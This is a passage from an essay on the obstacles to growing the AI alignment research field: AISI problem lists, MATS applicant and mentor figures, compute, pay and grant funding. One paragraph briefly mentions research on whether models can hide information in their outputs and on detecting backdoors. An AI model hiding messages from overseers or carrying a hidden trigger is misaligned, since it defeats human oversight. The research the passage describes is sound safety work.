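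The comparison with alignment also fails in three ways. Cryptographers already roughly agreed that they wanted to keep the eavesdropper from learning the message, so Goldwasser and Micali had a shared idea to make precise, whereas alignment researchers disagree about the idea itself. Cryptographers can also design a system simple enough to prove something about, but alignment researchers have to deal with whatever network the training produced. Finally, most definitions of alignment depend on what people value, unlike the definition of secrecy.

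Narrower parts of alignment are more like cryptography. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), invites work on whether a model can hide information in its outputs and when people can discover a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves. Goldwasser has worked on backdoors in machine learning. A cryptographer can define an undetectable backdoor without deciding what a good AI system would do.

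AI research grew without an agreed definition of intelligence. The speech recognition contests didn't need one because people could tell whether a transcript was right. This precedent is encouraging for research on reducing sycophancy, but less so for research on supervising a system whose work nobody can check.

### Problem lists for outsiders

Researchers could also leave the overall goal unsettled and publish well-defined problems within each agenda. They would only need to agree that solving a problem would help if its agenda's assumptions are right, which they could do while disagreeing about which agenda is best.

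AISI is trying this with its Alignment Project, a research fund it launched in July 2025. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (AISI, 2025) calls for researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) made a similar appeal to users of Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs. He wanted more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification to work on safety, including people new to it.

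The project sorts its problems by academic field, so an outsider can start from what she knows. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* has nine entries, most with a summary, a reason the problem matters, some subproblems and suggested reading. One entry, on the independence of evidence, would make sense to a statistician who had never thought about alignment. AISI explains that people will often have to judge an AI system's claim using evidence the system itself supplies. Several pieces of evidence may look independent but come from the same source, which would make people too confident.

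For instance, suppose an AI system claims that a bridge design is safe, and an engineer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it is. The system offers five arguments, each three times as likely to turn up if the design is safe as if it isn't. If the arguments are independent, the odds become 3⁵, or 243 to 1, and the engineer should be 99.6% confident. If all five rest on the same simulation, they may be worth no more than one argument, in which case the odds are 3 to 1 and the engineer should be 75% confident.

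Asking more people to check may not help much, because human judges tend to share the same biases. If each judge's errors vary equally and any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of their average, as a share of one judge's, is:

0.3 + 0.7 / number of judges

With ten judges this is 0.37, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.3. A statistician would recognise the problem from surveys or medical trials.

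AISI lists five subproblems. One is how to tell in practice, preferably in engineering, mathematics or scientific research, whether pieces of evidence are independent. The statistician could start on this next week, and perhaps publish the result in a statistics journal, without a view on human extinction. Another is which formal kind of independence would guarantee that an oversight method works. She would first have to read about prover-estimator debate, in which one AI system breaks a claim into smaller claims and another estimates how likely each is to be true, and the entry lists two papers to read. She might need a collaborator who knows complexity theory, but she would know what help to ask for.

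The list addresses two worries about entering an unsettled field. The statistician doesn't have to choose new training first, and her result would still be useful to statisticians if alignment researchers abandoned debate. The list should particularly suit established researchers, who can contribute without giving up their subjects. A student without a specialism has less to contribute and would probably need a supervisor to choose an entry and judge her progress.

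AISI chose the problems, and they may not be the right ones. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* acknowledges that many of its questions focus on scalable oversight and debate, and that it covers other areas in less detail. It welcomes proposals on problems outside the list and directs readers to lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Someone who shares Wentworth's doubts about debate could object that AISI has only made more problems easier to work on, without showing that they are the ones that matter. The last of the nine entries, on "moonshots", is for people who want to find a different approach to building advanced AI safely. It has three suggested readings and no subproblems.

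## Money, computing power, mentors and jobs

A statistician who picks a problem from AISI's list still needs someone to pay for her time. So does a student who already thinks alignment matters and isn't put off by the field's missing benchmarks, reputation or disagreements over goals. If there are many people like these, alignment research may be small mainly because it has too few paid positions, and a better benchmark would only increase the number of people waiting for one.

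### Applications and places

MATS runs three-month programmes that pair would-be safety researchers with experienced mentors. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, but the programme's own counts suggest much slower growth. Rocket, Gil and colleagues report 461 applicants for summer 2023, and MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 2,203 for summer 2026, nearly five times as many.

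Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that applications were growing by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year. At that rate, they would grow by a factor of 2.7 to 4.9 over three years. A twentyfold rise over the same period would need a factor of 2.7 every year. The twentyfold figure may start from one of the first cohorts, when the programme was tiny.

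The table below compares three summers. The 2025 figures come from MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* and *Summer 2025*, and the 2026 places are those MATS announced in advance in *Summer 2026*.

| | Summer 2023 | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | 461 | 1,454 | 2,203 |
| Fellows | 60 | 98 | 120 (planned) |
| Mentors | 15 | 57 | 100 (planned) |
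| Applications per place | 7.7 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Fellows per mentor | 4.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

The application counts for 2025 and 2026 come from unsigned May 2026 analyses of MATS's data. These analyses occasionally contradict one another, so small differences in their figures mean little.

In 2026, nine out of ten applicants passed the first screen, in which a language model removed people who clearly fell short. Language models then scored the rest, which cut the pool to 804. Mentors ranked 189 of those, and 126 (5.7% of all applicants) got an offer. In 2023, the programme accepted 15% of applicants for its opening phase.

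Of the 2,203 applicants, 687 chose theory, although it has the fewest benchmarks of any part of alignment and its publication venues are among the least obvious to newcomers. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some may have added theory just in case, but nearly a third were at least willing to consider it.

Application totals overstate the number of people trying to enter the field, because the same people apply repeatedly. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the 2026 applicants had applied before. Kidd also encourages people to apply elsewhere, so adding up applications across programmes would count many people several times. He recalled an acceptance rate of about 2% at Anthropic's fellowship. He believed that applications to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, were growing by 370% a year, a rate he said couldn't last.

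### Who can mentor

Rocket and colleagues named mentors' time as the main limit on places, though money was also short that summer. A mentor often had only an hour or two a week to discuss technical work with a fellow. The programme would therefore rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than admit a weak one, and one mentor took nobody because no application was good enough.

Since then the number of mentors has risen nearly sevenfold, while the number of fellows has only doubled. Some mentors now work in teams that share fellows, so the ratios in the table probably exaggerate the change. There seem to be enough people willing to mentor, but too few whom MATS trusts to lead a project. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors and 57 took part.

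MATS chooses mentors by surveying 20 to 40 senior researchers and heads of organisations. It adds some others for variety, since Kidd thinks the panel may be biased. He said the panel had tended to rate governance researchers relatively low, even though it included many of them. Surveying a panel is a sensible way to judge mentors in a field without agreed standards, but it gives established researchers and leaders a large say in which research agendas newcomers learn. A student with an unusual idea needs a mentor whose work the panel likes, as well as a place in the programme.

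Most of the 2023 MATS fellows would not have given up on alignment research if they hadn't got a place. Asked what they would probably have done that summer instead, 50% said independent research, 46% said studying on their own and 41% said a job at a technology company (they could choose more than one). One would have continued a thesis in pure mathematics, and another would have helped with capabilities research. In an optional survey, all 17 fellows who compared the two summers thought they would have spent the time less usefully without MATS. People who enjoyed a free summer of research would probably say that anyway, but a beginner working alone can easily spend two months on an idea that a mentor would have quickly ruled out.

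### Models and computing power

According to Transformer, training one of the most advanced models in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. No university can do this, but few alignment projects require it. The researcher who wanted a chatbot to mention the flaws in a restaurant plan could test it by paying to send it messages. To look for the problem inside the network, she would need the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Some developers publish their models' weights, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private.

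Kidd thinks that open-weight models such as Qwen and Llama are now good enough for excellent interpretability research, because they can do what the most advanced models could do not long ago. He is less confident that they are good enough for research on scalable oversight. Researchers studying when a weak model fails to supervise a strong one will want the strongest model they can get, since the failure may appear only when the gap in ability is wide.

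Computing costs are less of an obstacle than they may seem, at least for modest projects. MATS offers each fellow in its January 2027 programme $24,000 of computing. If a suitable chip rents for $3 an hour, that covers 8,000 hours, or eight chips running continuously for about six weeks. A fellow could train many small models with that, but nothing close to a commercial chatbot. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested also worked on small models, and a person could repeat most of that work on a similar budget.

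Researchers may still stay away because they think they need more access than is necessary. David Krueger told Transformer that many feel they have to work in industry to study the best models, and that work done without access can feel less relevant. Transformer also reports that access varies within companies, and that some employees say they have little more than academics do. A professor who assumes that everyone at OpenAI can inspect the internals of its latest model may therefore overestimate her disadvantage. But she can't do some research without a company's permission, such as testing a change to how it trains its largest model.

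### Jobs after training

Kidd said that 80% of the 446 people who had completed MATS had permanent jobs in AI safety, counting some independent researchers who live on grants. The programme's website now gives a figure of 75% for everyone who took part before 2026. In an older follow-up, *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, 61% of the people who had stayed on for a longer research period were working full-time on AI safety within five months.

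These are good results, but MATS chooses its fellows carefully, and many of them would have found work in the field anyway. A fairer test would compare the fellows with the 63 people whom mentors ranked in 2026 but who went onto the waiting list, by the share of each group with safety jobs in two years. If the shares are similar, the programme's results come mostly from whom it selects.

In a 2025 MATS survey of former participants, 32 said they had gained better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The 123 respondents chose to reply and were probably more successful than average. Better skills make someone a better researcher, whereas a stronger CV or a reference mainly helps them get hired ahead of somebody else. To the extent that programme places provide this hiring advantage, adding more of them would change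 who gets the jobs without creating any.

Kidd cited an estimate that the number of people in AI safety grows by about 25% a year. At that rate, the field would roughly double in three years, while applications to MATS would grow by a factor of 2.7 to 4.9. Anthropic's alignment team was growing much faster than the field, tripling every year by his account, but the number of applicants is still rising faster than the number of jobs.

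Employers, however, told Kidd that they had the money and the need to hire, but that applicants weren't good enough. He attributed this partly to how the teams work. He believed that one manager on Anthropic's alignment team had 18 people reporting to them, and a manager with that many reports wants recruits who can soon run projects and supervise others. A competent beginner who needs an hour of advice every day is a poor fit. Kidd's job is to bring people up to the employers' standard, so he has a reason to see the problem this way, but his account explains how a graduate can find no openings while employers complain about a lack of talent.

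If he is right, junior jobs and mentors are both scarce because too few experienced people are available to supervise. Donors can't fix this quickly, because researchers need years to gain that experience.

At the end of the 2023 programme, 75% of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment. They had got past any doubts about the field's reputation, but then found that they needed papers to be hired. Kidd said that people with research experience do much better in MATS, and he advised many applicants to stay at university and finish a doctorate.

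### Pay

Few reliable figures compare the pay of alignment and capabilities staff at the same company. Kidd thought the leading companies pay both at the same rates, with junior engineers earning about $350,000 a year. He guessed that mid-level and senior staff earn over $1 million, even on safety teams, but said he had no private data. Non-profits pay less and cannot offer shares.

These rough figures suggest that how much pay a researcher gives up depends more on her employer than on her subject. A capabilities researcher at OpenAI may lose nothing by moving to an alignment team there, but could lose most of her income by joining a non-profit. According to Transformer, a computer science doctoral student in any subject receives about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, so she has a financial reason to leave university but not much of one to avoid alignment.

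MATS offers a $19,200 stipend and free housing for its next programme. A 23-year-old may find this generous, but a 45-year-old with a mortgage and two children in school probably won't. She would also have to spend three months away from home without knowing whether she would get a job afterwards.

### How researchers rate the obstacles

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers about obstacles to research with human participants, such as interviews and experiments on users. Because of that focus, the answers don't explain why people stay out of alignment. Respondents rated how much each obstacle had affected them, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (a high impact), which allows practical shortages to be compared with worries about careers.

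| Obstacle | All respondents | Technical researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lack of time | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Ethics approval | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Effect on publications | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Effect on career | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Time and funding scored more than twice as high as barriers as worries about publications and careers did, both overall and among technical researchers. But studies of people are unusually expensive. One interviewee had fully planned a $300,000 study but couldn't run it after losing a grant. Another said a computational paper costs under $1,000. Funding would probably have scored lower if the question had been about training small models, and lower still for proving theorems.

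The respondents had also worked in the field for 4.4 years on average, so worries about their careers hadn't kept them out. And a low average can hide a few people who suffer badly. One doctoral student said their adviser only wanted to improve benchmark scores and achieve AGI, so the student planned to "shoehorn in" the important questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

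"Lack of time" is ambiguous too. It can mean that a professor has too much teaching, and a grant can free her from that for a term. But a researcher who says she has no time for a study may mean that she prefers her other work, which is close to what many of Gates's interviewees said about alignment.

### What happened when funders offered money

In 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, offered $10 million for research on aligning AI systems more capable than people. Through its *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to university groups, non-profits and individuals. It also offered graduate students one-year fellowships worth $150,000, half of it for living costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI said it was looking for people new to the field.

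The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) puts the grants' acceptance rate below 2%. If the awards averaged $200,000, the money would have covered 50 of them, implying more than 2,500 applications, though the true number depends on the size of the awards.

The UK government's Alignment Project, which publishes the problem lists for outsiders, had a similar response. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It invited 101 applicants to submit full applications and announced 60 grants. It and its partners have £27 million for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

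These totals don't separate newcomers from people who already worked on alignment. But alignment research has far fewer established groups than the 466 institutions represented, so many of the applications probably came from places without one. That fits the idea that people outside the field will enter it when someone offers money and a well-defined problem.

The 800 applications also fit Steven Byrnes's worry that universities would take the money for work they were doing anyway. A software verification researcher might add two paragraphs about AI systems to an old proposal, and may be right that the work is relevant. An application takes only a few days to write, so 800 of them are better evidence that researchers want grants than that they want to change subject.

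To find out whether the money changed what people worked on, somebody could check whether the 60 successful applicants go on to publish much more alignment research than the 41 or so who reached the last round and missed out. If both groups publish about the same amount, the applicants were going to do the work anyway. The fund is still new, so it is early to look for results. Fast Grants recipients have had longer, so comparing their publications before and since 2024 would be a good place to start.

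Established researchers also have to consider how long the money will last. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* cites a New Yorker report that OpenAI has dissolved its superalignment team. OpenAI is now funding outside researchers through a pilot fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. Five months suits a recent graduate, but a professor who takes on a doctoral student has to find money for several years and might reasonably hesitate to build a group around a company's current priorities.

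### What the queues say about professors

Someone who thinks that benchmarks, reputation and disputes over goals matter little can point out that thousands of people already want to do alignment research and that the programmes turn most of them away. On this view, spending a million pounds on these applicants looks safer than spending it on trying to make the field more attractive.

The number of people who apply to MATS shows that some people want to work on alignment, but it doesn't measure how many others were put off. Everyone who applies has heard of alignment, believes it might be worth doing and can spare three months, so the barriers either didn't affect them or weren't high enough to stop them. Even 20,000 applicants could include almost no one who had been put off by a missing benchmark.

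Most of those who get in are young. The median MATS fellow is 27, and about 15% already have a doctorate. Rocket and colleagues said in 2023 that they wanted to reach more experienced researchers. The share of applicants educated to doctoral level rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in the winter of 2025–26, then apparently fell to 8% in summer 2026. The fall is probably a data error, since the categories for that summer add up to only 75%. The rise to 28% may not mean that more experienced researchers applied, because many of these applicants may have finished their theses only the year before.

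Grants suit professors better than fellowships do, because a professor can accept a grant without leaving her post or moving. Oxford's Department of Engineering Science won a Fast Grant, so at least some of the money has gone to established departments. A grant can pay for a student to start on alignment, but the professor's own time is harder to fund. She might spend an afternoon a week on the new project and still work mainly on computer vision.

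There is a strong case that lack of money and mentors is the main obstacle for students and recent graduates, but this is mostly guesswork for people who have spent fifteen years in another field. Nobody has shown that large numbers of professors are trying to enter alignment and failing because they lack funding. Gates's conversations, the closest thing to an outreach experiment, included only three full professors.

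### Whether more people would mean more useful work

An extra fellow takes up her mentor's time. Suppose a mentor spends five hours a week on each fellow, including reading drafts, and the fellow works 40 hours. The field breaks even if an hour of her research is worth an eighth of an hour of the mentor's. If it is worth a fifth, she contributes the equivalent of eight mentor hours a week, and the field gains. If it is worth a tenth, she contributes four, and the field would have got more done that summer without her. She may make up for the loss later by becoming a good researcher or a mentor, but only if she finds a job.

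Growth doesn't seem to have lowered the standard of fellows at MATS so far. In each of the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2025–26, mentors rated fellows between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 on average (MATS, 2026). But mentors may give most people a seven by default, and the ratings cover only people who passed a highly selective admissions process. They don't show whether that standard would hold if the programme took 500 fellows.

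Some evidence suggests that the programme rejects many people who would do just as well. In three of those cohorts, the information in people's applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A standard coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors judged the fellows' work. Both results cover only people who were admitted, and a test can appear to predict little among people who have already passed it. Even so, a programme that accepts one applicant in eighteen and can't predict performance very well must misjudge many applicants near the cutoff.

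Automation could make extra people either more or less useful. For failures that already have good benchmarks, Chen and colleagues' AI agents found better methods than human researchers had proposed, at a small fraction of the cost. Kidd expects AI to reduce the technical skill newcomers need and increase demand for people who can manage others and direct teams of agents. He also thinks young people have an advantage because they are used to the newest tools.

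That advantage may not last long if the tools keep getting easier to use. Choosing a problem and noticing that a convincing result is wrong are harder to learn, and people have mostly learned both by spending years on routine experiments like those that agents now run overnight. Experienced researchers from other fields may already have that judgement, so they are more valuable than they were in 2022, and the lack of evidence about how to recruit them is a bigger problem. Employers may stop paying beginners to do the routine work through which they would develop this judgement, because each employer can save money by hiring only people who are ready to supervise and leaving others to train them.
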